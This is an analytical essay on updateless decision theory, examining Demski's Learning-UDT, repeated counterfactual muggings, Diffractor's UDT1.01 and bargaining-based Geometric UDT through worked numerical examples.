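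The Eventual Learning agent with the schedule t/2 satisfies the commenter's reading but not Demski's. It uses P₀ for two weeks, then P₁ for two weeks, and so on, so it acts on every Pₙ at some point. But in the repeated mugging with a single coin, it pays for a while and then refuses forever, so its later decisions all disagree with P₀.

Demski also claims that an agent that follows both UDT and Eventual Learning satisfies Learning-UDT. This seems to need a further assumption. Suppose an agent makes the same choice between X and Y every week, starting in week 10, and three branches matter to it:

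- In the actual branch, X is better by 1 unit.
- A branch ruled out in week 1 rewards X by 3 units.
- A branch ruled out in week 2 rewards Y by 2 units.

These numbers already include the branches' prior probabilities. By P₀, X is ahead by 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 units. By P₁, which excludes the first of the other branches, Y is ahead by 1 unit. By P₂ and every later prior, X is ahead by 1 unit. An agent that always chooses X follows UDT. It also follows Eventual Learning with the schedule t/2, because it is already using P₅ when the choice first comes up. But it never makes the choice that is best by P₁.

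This agent doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong. It does what is best in its own branch, which is also best under its original prior. If the aim is for a UDT agent to act on what it has learned, lasting agreement between P₀ and sufficiently late priors would be enough, and Learning-UDT requires more than that. But Demski states the stronger condition, so a prior that meets it must also avoid this sort of disagreement.

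### Why the repeated mugging rules out every agent

In the mugging with a single coin, no agent can satisfy Learning-UDT. Under P₀, heads still has a probability of one half, so each payment is worth $4,950 before discounting. P₁ and every later prior include the result of the toss, so under them each payment loses $100. The condition for n = 0 therefore requires the agent to pay every week from some week onward, and the condition for n = 1 requires it to refuse every week from some week onward, so the two conditions conflict from the later of those weeks.

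Every available choice in this game violates one of the requirements, so the only remedy is a prior that leaves the game out or contains it in a weaker form.

The prior has to limit how much the heads branch can depend on what the agent does on tails, week after week. Making the game improbable isn't enough. Heads and tails both belong to the game, so lowering its probability shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor. If P₀ gives the game a probability of one in a billion, each payment is still worth one billionth of $4,950, and UDT pays forever unless something else in the prior outweighs that amount. Lizard World is different because the lizards compete with life on Earth for influence, so making them less probable does weaken them.

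### A prize that halves every week

Demski gives no formal bound, so this example only illustrates what such a bound could achieve. Suppose the agent's prior assigns probability 1 to Omega's prize halving every week, from $10,000 in week 0 to $5,000 in week 1, $2,500 in week 2, and so on. On heads, Omega would give the agent that week's prize if it predicted that the agent would pay that week on tails. On tails, Omega always asks for $100.

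| Week | Prize on heads | Value of paying by P₀ | Value of paying by P₁ and later priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| 1 | $5,000 | +$2,450 | −$100 |
| 5 | $312.50 | +$106.25 | −$100 |
| 6 | $156.25 | +$28.13 | −$100 |
| 7 | $78.13 | −$10.94 | −$100 |
| 8 | $39.06 | −$30.47 | −$100 |

The third column is half the prize minus half of $100. UDT pays in weeks 0 to 6 and refuses from week 7 onward, when the prize is worth less than the payment. Under all the updated priors, refusing is better every week. From week 7 onward it is also better under P₀, so the agent satisfies Learning-UDT in this game. The agent loses $700 on tails and gains $19,843.75 on heads, so the arrangement is worth about $9,572 before the toss, without discounting.

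This agent never updates the prior it decides by. It stops paying because the deal has become a bad one under that prior. It therefore has no reason to pay to bind its later choices, or to pay again later to undo the binding. The stakes also affect when it stops, as they should. If the first prize were $1 million, the agent would pay for fourteen weeks instead of seven, whereas the late updater stops on the same date whatever the prize.

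A similar limit can reduce the lizards' influence without changing Omega's offers. Suppose Omega tosses a new coin every week and the lizards, at a prior probability of one in a million, reward refusal with $10 billion in week 0 and half as much each week after that. Refusing is then worth $10,000 in week 0, $5,000 in week 1 and $2,500 in week 2, compared with just under $4,950 for paying. The agent obeys the lizards for two weeks, then ignores them and pays Omega, treating each new coin as undecided. Eventual Learning achieved the same result by updating.

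Both examples work because the rewards shrink under the prior, but nothing in the story of Omega or the lizards suggests that they would.

### Whether the restriction asks for delusion

Demski's imaginary critic objects that anyone who limits the entanglements in the prior has to explain why they are limited in reality too, or else they're "simply advising people to be delusional". Demski concedes, at least for now, that nothing in reality rules out the repeated mugging or Lizard World.

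This concession has a serious drawback. Imagine that a thousand of your neighbours have played Omega's game. Those whose coins landed heads and who would have paid on tails have been collecting $10,000 a week for twenty years, and the prize has never dropped. Then Omega offers you the same game. If you have the halving prior, you must expect that, in your own case, the prize would have shrunk to almost nothing within a few months. Your neighbours' experience can't change that expectation, because your prior gives a constant prize a probability of zero.

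With a discount factor of 0.999 a week, paying forever would be worth $4.95 million before the toss, while paying for seven weeks is worth about $34,500. An agent with the restricted prior therefore gives up more than 99 percent of the value of a real offer to avoid being controlled by imaginary ones. This mistake saves the agent money if the coin lands tails, but half of the agents that play will see heads, and Omega will stop paying them after seven weeks.

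One could soften the restriction by letting the prior include a few credible kinds of permanent entanglement. But then someone must specify which kinds are credible, and the agent will fail to satisfy Learning-UDT whenever it encounters one.

### The comparison with traps

In a footnote, Demski gives two reasons for remaining interested in the restriction. The first is an analogy with a common assumption in learning theory, the mathematical study of when an agent can learn to do well. A *trap* is a mistake that cannot be undone. If an unfamiliar button might kill an agent, it can't safely find out what the button does by pressing it, and an agent that takes such possibilities seriously may never explore at all. Theorists therefore often assume that there are no traps and ask how well an agent can learn. As Demski says, we don't believe the universe is free of deadly traps, but we may need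 to assume it is in order to study learning. Likewise, a branch that can stay entangled with another forever can stop a UDT agent from learning, so we may want to assume that this doesn't happen and see what follows.

The comparison is a good defence of a research programme, because a theorem can state openly that it assumes limited entanglements, and it could tell us what agents can learn when that assumption holds. But Learning-UDT puts the limit into the agent's own beliefs, which are what the critic was asking about. A robot that believes there are no traps will walk off a cliff, whereas a theorist can assume there are no traps in a proof and still build a robot that avoids cliffs.

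Kosoy makes a related comparison in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Being careful about traps requires relying on your prior, and this keeps you from discovering every opportunity you might have had, much as staying faithful to a counterfactual world keeps you from fully learning. On this view, caution and learning really do conflict, and an assumption that removes the conflict from the mathematics doesn't remove it from the world. (Kosoy's own proposal treats facts of logic differently from facts of physics.)

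Another commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that no general formalism will solve the problem, because agents that update are vulnerable to harmful information and agents that don't update stay entrenched forever. The commenter proposed that we instead study our particular environment to learn which traps we are likely to meet and how to recognise them. Demski replied that theoretical work always needs simplifying assumptions, and that researchers can gradually make them more realistic, often without losing the essential picture. For example, Newton's theory of gravity makes mostly the same predictions in practice as general relativity.

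That reply works only if the theory still behaves tolerably when its assumptions are slightly false. Demski accepts this standard elsewhere in the discussion, where he says that a theory should handle the excluded cases "somewhat sanely". By that standard, an agent with a restricted prior should lose only a little when it meets an entanglement slightly larger than its prior allowed. In the halving example, the loss depends on how far the real prize departs from the expected one. If the real prize fell by 40 percent a week instead of 50, it would exceed $100 through week 9, so the agent would stop three payments early. Without discounting, it would lose about $124 out of a prior value of nearly $12,000. If the prize never fell, the agent would lose almost everything. So a restricted prior can be a reasonable approximation in a world where entanglements fade, but we'd need some reason to think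 that they fade in ours.

### Finitely many correlations

Demski's second reason is that some versions of UDT for agents with limited computing power might automatically have limited entanglements. An entanglement exists in the agent's beliefs. The agent pays Omega because it thinks Omega's simulation is correlated with what the agent itself would do. An agent with limited computing power can concretely believe in only finitely many such correlations at a given time.

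This would answer the critic if it worked, because the agent wouldn't have to deny anything about reality. It would just have no room for an endless list of correlations. But a limit on how many correlations the agent can believe in at once doesn't limit how many it believes in over its lifetime. In the repeated mugging, the agent only has to believe each week that Omega predicted what it does that week. It can hold this belief, pay, and forget it before the next visit.

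The agent can also express infinitely many correlations in one short belief, such as "Omega predicts me every week", just as you can believe that every even number is divisible by two without storing a separate belief about each one. And limiting the number of correlations does not limit their strength. A single belief about lizards who reward a lifetime without umbrellas is enough to stop the agent from ever using one. Demski presents the idea only as a suspicion, and it would need something more, such as a reason why a limited agent should drop old correlations or trust general ones less.

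### Why an agent can't plan for everything

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) is the closest technical work to a bound of this kind. In this sequence of posts, a pseudonymous researcher tried to turn UDT into something an agent with limited computing power could run. The opening post explains why some restriction is unavoidable.

Suppose an agent makes one of two observations in each round, then takes one of two actions. A policy specifies an action for every history of observations. With ten rounds there are 1,023 histories at which the agent acts, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. UDT 1.1 in its basic form has to evaluate all of them. In general, with A actions, O observations and n rounds, the number of policies is roughly A to the power of Oⁿ, which grows doubly exponentially in n.

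Faster computers wouldn't fix this, because the environment can depend on the whole policy. For any policy, we can describe an environment that gives a good outcome only to agents that follow that policy in every circumstance. No agent can do well in all of these environments. Diffractor compares this to learning an arbitrary yes-or-no rule about strings of binary digits. If the rule can be anything, you can't infer the answer for one string from the answers for others, so you have to observe nearly all of them. A modest number of examples can be enough when the rule belongs to a restricted class.

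*UDT1.01* therefore predicts that nobody will find a prior with good properties that covers every environment equally, and that anyone who does find a good prior will have given most of its weight, perhaps without noticing, to a smaller class of environments with more structure. This prediction is unproven, but it bears directly on Learning-UDT. It suggests that any agent that has to learn how its own choices affect predictors will need some limit on its prior, so limiting the prior isn't just an ad hoc way to rescue UDT from lizards. It doesn't show that a limit on entanglements is the right one.

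Information that comes from thinking raises another difficulty. An agent can plan what to do if it rains. But to choose a good plan, it has to estimate things like how much an umbrella would help, and the results of these calculations are also a kind of observation. Diffractor distinguishes *plannable* observations, for which the agent can write down a response beforehand, from *unplanned* ones, to which it just reacts. The agent could also plan for the results of its own calculations, but that makes the list of possible histories far longer, and choosing responses for the longer list requires new calculations. At some point it has to use results it didn't plan for. A UDT agent that settles everything at the start must therefore either know an enormous amount already or make its plans in ignorance.

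### Limiting how much one choice can affect

Diffractor explores a restriction called *local affineness*, which requires the probability of each observation to be a constant plus a separate contribution from each of the agent's possible choices. The effect of a choice in one situation then doesn't depend on what the agent would do in any other situation. Counterfactual mugging meets this requirement, since the probability that Omega pays on heads equals the probability that the agent pays on tails. A lizard who pays only if the agent refuses Omega on a thousand separate occasions doesn't meet it, because each refusal matters only if the agent also makes the other 999.

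The restriction makes environments much easier to describe. With two actions, two observations and ten rounds, an unrestricted environment takes more than 10³⁰⁸ numbers to specify. Diffractor estimates that a locally affine one takes about four million. A few thousand may be enough if the agent tracks only how its choices affect its expected utility, without working out every way they do so.

It also lets us measure how strongly situations are linked. Let b and h be two situations the agent might be in. The *influence* of h on b, written m_b(h), is the amount by which the probability of the next observation at b changes when the agent switches from one action to the other at h. In the earlier deterrence example, a policy of retaliating lowered the probability of an attack from 0.5 to 0.01, so the influence of that choice on whether the attack happens is 0.49. In the mugging, the influence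 of paying on whether Omega hands over the prize is 1.

If all the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the influences on any one event can add up to at most 1. If the agent switches from always taking whichever action makes the event more likely to always taking the other action, the event's probability falls by the sum of all the influences, and it can't fall by more than 1.

This means the lizards can't make every decision crucial at the same time. Suppose they reward an agent with a probability equal to the fraction of a thousand decisions on Earth in which it obeys them. Each decision then has an influence of 0.001, for a total of 1. If they reward only perfect obedience, each decision has an influence of 1 for an agent that always obeys, for a total of 1,000. In an environment where these separate effects add up, an agent that never obeys would have a "probability" of −999 of getting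 the reward. Diffractor calls an environment *strongly* locally affine only if its probabilities are genuine, which excludes this case. The weaker version allows such impossible numbers because they arise when one approximates a complicated environment by the effects of small changes to a policy.

To estimate when an agent will act for the sake of another branch, Diffractor compares μ(h), the prior probability of reaching situation h, with the influence that h has on some event b, such as what happens at the start of the agent's life. The agent will mostly do what is best in its own situation if μ(h) is larger, but will tend to choose based on the effect on b if the influence is larger. The test is only approximate because the size of the rewards also matters.

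The expected number of times the agent ends up in a situation of the second kind is the sum of μ(h) over all situations where μ(h) is smaller than m_b(h). That sum can't exceed the sum of the influences, which is at most 1. So on average, b will override the agent's ordinary concerns at most once.

An unlucky agent can still do much worse than the average. Along one particular history, the influences might be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while the probabilities of getting that far are 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. The influences add up to 1, as allowed, but they are larger than the probabilities at every step. An agent that lives through this history will obey every time. Diffractor therefore also suggests a stronger requirement, that for every event b and every endless history with situations h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on,

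(1/n) × Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ m_b(hᵢ)/μ(hᵢ) tends to 0 as n grows.

This would make the agent obey any one early commitment less and less often. It is a goal for future designs, and the sequence lists several variants without settling on one.

Even this requirement doesn't exclude the repeated mugging. In that game, the payment on tails in a given week affects only what Omega does on heads in the same week. A single choice influences each of these events, so the total influence on it is 1, and the average above tends to zero. The agent still pays forever, because every week there is a new event to pay for. A proof of Learning-UDT would need to limit the influence on each event and also, as the halving prize does, the combined value of all the events in other branches that depend on the agent's choices.

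### When to defer to an earlier self

An agent that can't plan everything at the start also needs to decide which of its selves to trust. Later selves know more, so it usually makes sense to leave decisions to them. The exception is when the agent expects a later self to misjudge what its choices achieve, for example because it will ignore benefits in branches it has ruled out. Diffractor proposes different treatment for different effects of a choice:

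- For effects on the agent's own future, it uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on whether it would have reached its present situation at all, as in deterrence, it uses the beliefs of the past self whose prospects were at stake.
- For effects in another branch, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which branch it was in.

Suppose Omega reveals a toss in week 10. In week 11, the agent uses its beliefs from just before the reveal to value the prize on heads. Those beliefs still give heads a probability of one half, but they include everything else the agent had learned by then, such as how reliable Omega is. Beliefs from week 2 would be less informed, and the week-2 self would have preferred to wait and decide later. Beliefs from after the reveal would leave out the heads branch. The proposal also lets the agent break a commitment if its own branch turns out to matter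 far more than the earlier self expected.

This is a more sensible way to choose a prior than the late updater's timetable, because it depends on what the agent knew, not on how long ago the agent learned it. But it gives the agent no reason to stop paying for a single coin. In week 1,000, the latest self that didn't know how the coin landed is still the self from just before week 10's visit. And if the agent knew from its first day that it was on Earth, the latest self that was unsure about Lizard World is the newborn one, with its original prior. The rule therefore has to rely on limited influence to restrict how much Lizard World affects the agent's choices.

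### How much anyone has proved

The limit on total influence in strongly locally affine environments is a simple mathematical fact. It doesn't guarantee that choosing one action at a time, as UDT 1.0 does, will produce the best policy. Diffractor shows this with a game in which an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights. Each probability depends on the agent's choice in a straightforward way, but the expected utility is

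0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is greatest when p is one quarter. Whether fighting a little more often is a good idea depends on how often the agent already fights, so it has to know something about its overall policy.

The proposed algorithm, also called UDT1.01, would improve a policy in small steps, each time favouring the action that seems to help most if taken slightly more often. Diffractor reports that, whatever procedures an agent currently uses to respond to its observations, adding a little UDT1.01 looks at least as good, by the agent's own estimates, as adding a little of any other procedure. This result depends on assumptions that Diffractor considers worryingly strong, and it concerns small improvements, so it doesn't show that the agent will reach the best policy. The agent's beliefs were meant to come from a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities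 to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, but Diffractor couldn't get the algorithm to work with one.

Demski's open problem is whether there is a rich prior under which ordinary UDT satisfies Learning-UDT, and whether an agent with that prior could learn to act optimally in a broad class of situations that includes counterfactual muggings. An algorithm alone would not solve it. Demski thinks that if such a prior exists, one could prove that the agent doesn't become updateful, since it would have to learn to pay Omega. But Demski says it is unclear whether anyone can construct one, and credits Diffractor with "at least some progress" on the problem. *UDT1.01* describes the attempt to formalise UDT as one that didn't quite succeed but produced new insights and the outline of an algorithm. Diffractor planned ten posts and promised the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence's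 index listed only five in December 2025.

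## Bargaining between branches instead of fixed probabilities

Eventual Learning updates the prior and Learning-UDT restricts it, but both still sum over branches as UDT does, so one branch with a large enough reward can outweigh all the others. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discusses a different way of combining branches, which Demski credits to Diffractor and Scott Garrabrant. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out what policy they would agree on, as if each were a party to a negotiation. The bargain then determines how much each hypothesis counts, so heads and tails needn't have equal weight even if the coin is fair.

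### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule for such negotiations in 1950. It starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. The rule excludes any deal that leaves someone worse off than that, and picks the one with the largest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one. Suppose two people can divide $100 but get nothing if they fail to agree. An equal split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, which is the highest possible product. If the first person could get $40 elsewhere, the best split would be $70 to $30, because each of them then gains $30.

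Multiplying one party's utilities by a million multiplies every product by a million, so it doesn't change which deal is chosen. This is the main difference from adding utilities, where a party with bigger numbers has more influence over the choice. The exclusion step matters because two losses multiply to a positive number, so without it the rule could choose a deal that hurts everyone. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a 2025 explanation of Garrabrant's ideas, makes this point.

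### Five visits from Omega

Demski gives an example in a footnote. Omega visits the agent five times about the same coin flip, and the agent starts with $500 in either branch. If it pays $100 on k of those visits when the coin lands tails, it ends up with 500 − 100k dollars on tails and 500 + 10,000k dollars on heads. Demski sets the disagreement point at $0 for both branches, so the agent maximises the product of the two final sums.

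| Payments (k) | Final sum on heads | Final sum on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses, whereas UDT with equal probabilities pays all five times. Nash's rule normally allows parties to agree on a lottery. If Omega's prizes match the agent's chance of paying, the best deal is to pay twice and then pay a third time with probability 0.475, which averages 2.475 payments.

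We can also find weights that would make this choice look like ordinary expected utility maximisation. In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, Diffractor explains that any deal that can't be improved for one party without hurting another also maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and that we can work out the weights from the deal. Here each payment takes $100 from the tails branch and adds $10,000 to the heads branch. Stopping partway can maximise a weighted sum only if these amounts are equal once weighted, so heads must have a weight of 1/101. The fair coin therefore counts as if it had less than a 1 percent chance of landing heads. At that weight, though, every number of payments from zero to five is equally good, so the choice of two payments comes from the product and can't be derived from the weights alone.

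### Why the tails branch would agree

The result of the example depends heavily on the disagreement point. Setting it at $0 means that both branches lose all their money if there is no deal, but nothing in the story would take it away. If the tails branch can keep its $500 without a deal, every payment is a loss for it, so the agent never pays. If each branch is sure of $250 without a deal, the agent pays once, and if each is sure of $400, it doesn't pay at all.

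Demski acknowledges that the branch that benefits from the mugging has nothing to offer the branch that pays. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how people usually get around this problem. Alice and Bob are dividing a hundred tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. Bob should take all of them and pay Alice a share of the proceeds. Similarly, a heads branch that gains $10,000 could easily compensate a tails branch that loses $100, but it has no way to send the money.

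Demski suggests imagining an agreement to pay Omega *sometimes* as part of a larger bargain, but doesn't say what that bargain would contain. It could involve a second predictor who uses the same coin in reverse. This predictor asks for $100 on heads and rewards the agent on tails if it would have paid. If the second prize is also $10,000, an agent that pays both predictors gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so both branches would agree to pay even if they could keep their money by refusing. If the second prize is only $50, the best bargain is to pay the second predictor always and Omega about a quarter of the time. The tails branch then gains about $25 on average and the heads branch about $2,450.

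So a larger bargain can do what Demski wants, but only if the prior includes favours in both directions between branches. Suitable favours aren't guaranteed to exist for every mugging, and Nesov's original story doesn't include any.

### Large stakes and repeated visits

The agent in Demski's example learns nothing new from Omega's later visits, just as in the endless mugging, even though it stops paying after two. If Omega came only once and let the agent hand over any multiple of $100, with a proportional prize on heads, the agent would choose to pay $200 for the same reason. One reader of Demski's essay asked whether there was any reason to discuss repeated muggings instead of single ones with higher stakes, and for the bargaining argument there doesn't seem to be.

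The agent also stops paying because it has little money. With these prizes, the product is highest when the tails branch gives up 49.5 percent of its money. An agent that started with $5,000 would pay on all five visits. In the endless mugging, suppose the agent has $1,000 a week to spare in either branch and discounts the future by a factor of 0.999 a week. Its future income is worth $1 million today, and paying Omega every week would cost only $100,000 of that, so it pays forever, as UDT does.

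Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) groups Nash bargaining with several other methods that tend to maximise a geometric expectation. *The Geometric Expectation* defines this as the product of each value raised to the power of its probability. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of the value. With equal probabilities, two payments give a geometric expectation of √(300 × 20,500), or about $2,480, compared with $500 for never paying.

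An ordinary UDT agent with a 50-50 prior would therefore also pay twice if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. It would be risk-averse and wouldn't need any bargaining between hypotheses. *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation* accepts the mathematical equivalence but argues that the two descriptions express different ideas. That is reasonable, since bargaining concerns fairness between parties, while logarithmic utility describes how much an extra dollar matters. But the five-visit example is still weak evidence for bargaining, because a familiar assumption about money gives the same answer. Garrabrant's case for such methods also doesn't depend on repetition. *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* says there is good reason to use Kelly betting, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, even for a single round.

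### Greedy branches

Bargaining looks like a more promising way to limit Lizard World's influence. Demski asks whether an agent could justify eventually ignoring branches that claim too many entanglements, on the grounds that they are "greedy". He compares them to *utility monsters*, imaginary beings that enjoy resources so much that maximising total happiness would mean giving them everything. He leaves the problem open, but a simple model shows what bargaining can contribute.

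Suppose the lizards have prior probability e and pay a reward of R multiplied by the fraction x of Omega's offers that the agent refuses on Earth. The Earth hypothesis gets $4,950 multiplied by the fraction the agent accepts. If both hypotheses get nothing without a deal, and each one's bargaining power equals its probability, the agent maximises

(R × x)ᵉ × (4,950 × (1 − x))¹⁻ᵉ.

The maximum is at x = e, whatever the size of R. If the probability e is one in a million, the agent accepts one in a million of the lizards' offers, even if they promise $10 billion or $10 trillion. Ordinary UDT would accept every time. Making more demands doesn't help the lizards either. If the agent can randomise, Earth always keeps at least 1 − e of the most it could have had, however many decisions the lizards care about.

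This is an advantage over adding utilities, and unlike a cap on utility, it doesn't require the agent to treat very large rewards as equal. But it depends on giving hypotheses bargaining power in proportion to their probability. With equal power, the agent would obey the lizards half the time no matter how improbable they were. The rule also limits the influence of large rewards even when they are credible. In the bargain between heads and tails, raising Omega's prize from $10,000 to $10 million increases the share of its money the agent gives up only from 49.5 percent to just under 50 percent.

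More importantly, the lizards keep their share forever. If their prior probability is one half, as in Demski's original example, the agent refuses half of Omega's offers even after forty years on Earth. Bargaining limits how much a strange world can influence the agent, but the calculation doesn't take into account evidence against that world.

### Geometric UDT

In 2025 Demski published a more precise proposal, *Geometric UDT*, which brings evidence back in through the disagreement point. If the hypotheses can't agree, the agent follows the policy β that an updateful agent would choose. Otherwise it picks the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses Hᵢ, of

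E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, β).

Demski also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. In either version, no hypothesis does worse than it would with an updateful agent.

In Demski's example, people are building a superintelligent machine and don't know whether human values favour puppies or rainbows. They consider each equally likely, and the machine will find out within three seconds of being switched on. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in its own universe, a machine following UDT makes puppies in the puppy universe and rainbows in the rainbow universe. The problem comes from hypotheses that also assign value to what the machine does in other universes, which Demski calls *nosy neighbours*. Puppies are worth 90 per universe if humans value puppies, and rainbows are worth 100 per universe if humans value rainbows.

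| Policy | Value if humans value puppies | Value if humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what humans in that universe value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A machine using UDT always makes rainbows, even after it has learned that humans value puppies. A machine using geometric UDT starts from the bottom row, the policy of an updateful machine. Any policy that does better under one hypothesis does worse under the other, so the machine keeps the bottom row. Demski says that the agent in effect replaces its *honest* prior, the one it believes, with a *fair* one. Here, a weight of about 53 percent on puppies would be enough to make the bottom row as good as always making rainbows.

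A commenter objected that if we don't care which universe we are in, the right answer is always to make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that Geometric UDT is better according to our true values, whatever they turn out to be. That doesn't hold as a comparison with ordinary UDT, because if humans value rainbows, Geometric UDT gets 100 and UDT gets 200. Geometric UDT is more like insurance, which gives up 5 units on average to avoid getting nothing if humans value puppies. That tradeoff may well be worthwhile, but the honest prior alone isn't a reason to make it.

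Demski doesn't apply the rule to Omega or the lizards in that essay. When we apply it to Omega, the result depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay, because paying lowers the value of the tails hypothesis by $100 compared with the updateful policy. If one hypothesis covers both heads and tails, paying raises its value by $4,950, so nothing in the game itself stops the agent from paying. The division therefore decides which facts the agent is updateless about. This fits a question Demski raised in 2024, whether agents should use ordinary expectations for some kinds of uncertainty and geometric ones for others, but it doesn't tell us which kinds should get which.

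If Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, the agent can safely ignore lizards who want it never to use an umbrella. An updateful agent would use one in the rain, and the bargain can't leave the Earth hypothesis worse off than that. But Demski's original lizards reward updateful behaviour, which is how the agent behaves at the disagreement point. Any policy that pays Omega loses that reward, so the bargain excludes it unless the agent can compensate the Lizard World hypothesis in some other way. Any positive probability therefore gives that hypothesis a veto, whereas under ordinary UDT it loses its influence if it is improbable enough.

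Demski points out another difficulty, which arises when two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, so that neither can gain without the other losing. If a change would benefit every other hypothesis and leave this pair unaffected, both of their gains are zero, which makes the whole product zero. The rule is then indifferent between the improvement and the disagreement point. A broad prior may well contain such pairs, for example a Lizard World and an Anti-Lizard World. Under ordinary UDT, opposite worlds might have cancelled out. Demski suggests looking for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses and ignoring the others, but this requires a way to choose its members.

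### Whether a bargaining agent is consistent

Garrabrant's version of geometric rationality drops *independence*, a standard axiom of expected utility. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when both options come with the same chance of some third outcome C. *Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational* illustrates the violation with a married couple. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like much better than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. Because Bob would gain so much from the job, they plan to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it.

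Suppose the job falls through, and somebody offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they now reconsidered, comparing only the two cities, they would pay the penny to undo their own plan. Garrabrant answers that they decline because they are updateless. They still count how well Bob would have done in California, so they stick to the policy they agreed on.

The same answer works for the agent in Demski's five-visit example, as long as it remembers the original bargain. After two payments it has $300 on tails and would have $20,500 on heads, and a third payment would lower the product of the two amounts from 6.15 million to 6.10 million. But if the agent updated on tails before bargaining again, the heads branch would carry no weight and the agent would never pay. If it kept both branches but treated their current holdings as a new disagreement point, it would also refuse every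 further payment. An agent that expects to bargain again in either of these ways has a reason to bind itself beforehand, much like one that updates late.

Demski says that Geometric UDT, unlike Garrabrant's theory, satisfies the standard axioms, because the agent's policy maximises expected utility under the fair prior. This helps with consistency but doesn't always guarantee it. In the five-visit example, the weights that justify two payments make five look equally good, so a later self that inherited only the weights could give away all its money. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* similarly says that agents that agree on lotteries have to keep track of the plan they are following. It lists as an open question how to make such agents fully consistent.

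An agent that sticks to one bargain can still learn in some ways. Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) analyses a machine that acts for several people with different beliefs. If its policy can't be improved for one person without hurting another, the machine must give more priority over time to those whose beliefs better predict what it observes. In effect, the people have bet their influence on their predictions. If every week on Earth brings evidence that is twice as likely under one person's beliefs as under another's, the first person's relative priority grows about a millionfold in twenty weeks.

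This would solve the lizard problem if the lizards cared only about what the agent did in Lizard World. They would lose influence over what it did on Earth because they predict Earth badly, but they wouldn't mind because they never expected the agent to see Earth. Demski's lizards, however, reward the agent for its policy on Earth, so they would insist on keeping some control over that policy. A bargain made at the start has to give them the share determined by the original prior and the disagreement point, and the agent can stay consistent only by honouring that bargain.

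## Whether the prior deserves the agent's trust

Updating late, restricting the prior and bargaining between hypotheses all stop an agent from simply doing what is best according to its original prior. An imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objects that UDT gives up the best local action only for a good reason, so learning in Demski's sense requires the agent to ignore good reasons. For example, an agent that goes without an umbrella for the lizards' sake is making a sacrifice that is worthwhile according to its prior.

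### Prior reasons and good reasons

Demski accepts part of this, agreeing that if you trust the prior, updatelessness is best wherever updating is, and in some other cases too. But in a problem such as counterfactual mugging, we stipulate that the prior describes reality. We know the coin is fair, so we can see why the heads branch should count. An agent that starts with Solomonoff's prior may obey the lizards only because some short program happens to describe them. The agent then has a reason according to its prior, but, as Demski writes, "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'."

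The critic answers that the agent can't make this distinction without relying on its prior. The prior is subjective, and the agent sees it as the most accurate description of reality it can articulate, so the agent must trust it.

Demski suspects that people who say this are treating the prior as more than subjective. He compares them to someone who uses Solomonoff's prior to make predictions and ends up believing that every possible computation exists somewhere. If every computation existed, and the prior measured how common each was, the lizards would be real and somebody would collect their reward. But if the prior only records what the agent guessed before seeing any evidence, the sacrifice may benefit nobody. The critic denies making this mistake.

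In the discussion under *Geometric UDT*, Demski says that probabilities in UDT feel more like a "caring measure", which expresses how much the agent cares about what happens in each branch. This alternative reading of the prior would help the critic, because no observation can show that an agent cares about the wrong things. But it would also undercut the claim that the prior deserves trust because it is accurate.

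### Why an agent rates its own beliefs highest

The critic's next argument relies on a result about the practical value of beliefs. In *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) asks how much an agent should expect to lose by deciding with one set of probabilities instead of another.

In Levinstein's example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. With the umbrella, she loses 1 unit of utility if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. Without it, she loses 4 units if it rains and nothing otherwise. She should take it if her probability of rain is above 0.4. If her probability is 0.3, she expects to lose 1.7 units with the umbrella and 1.2 without it, so she leaves it at home. If she acted on somebody else's probability of 0.5, she would take the umbrella and, by her own probability, expect to lose 0.5 units more.

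Acting on a probability of 0.35 would make no difference here, because it's also below two fifths. But Alice doesn't know which decisions she will face, and another might have a threshold of 0.32. Levinstein uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to average over all the decisions she might face. The result is a *proper scoring rule*, a measure of error by which an agent never expects another probability to do better than her own. If Alice thinks the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the rule is *strictly* proper, so she expects every other probability to do worse.

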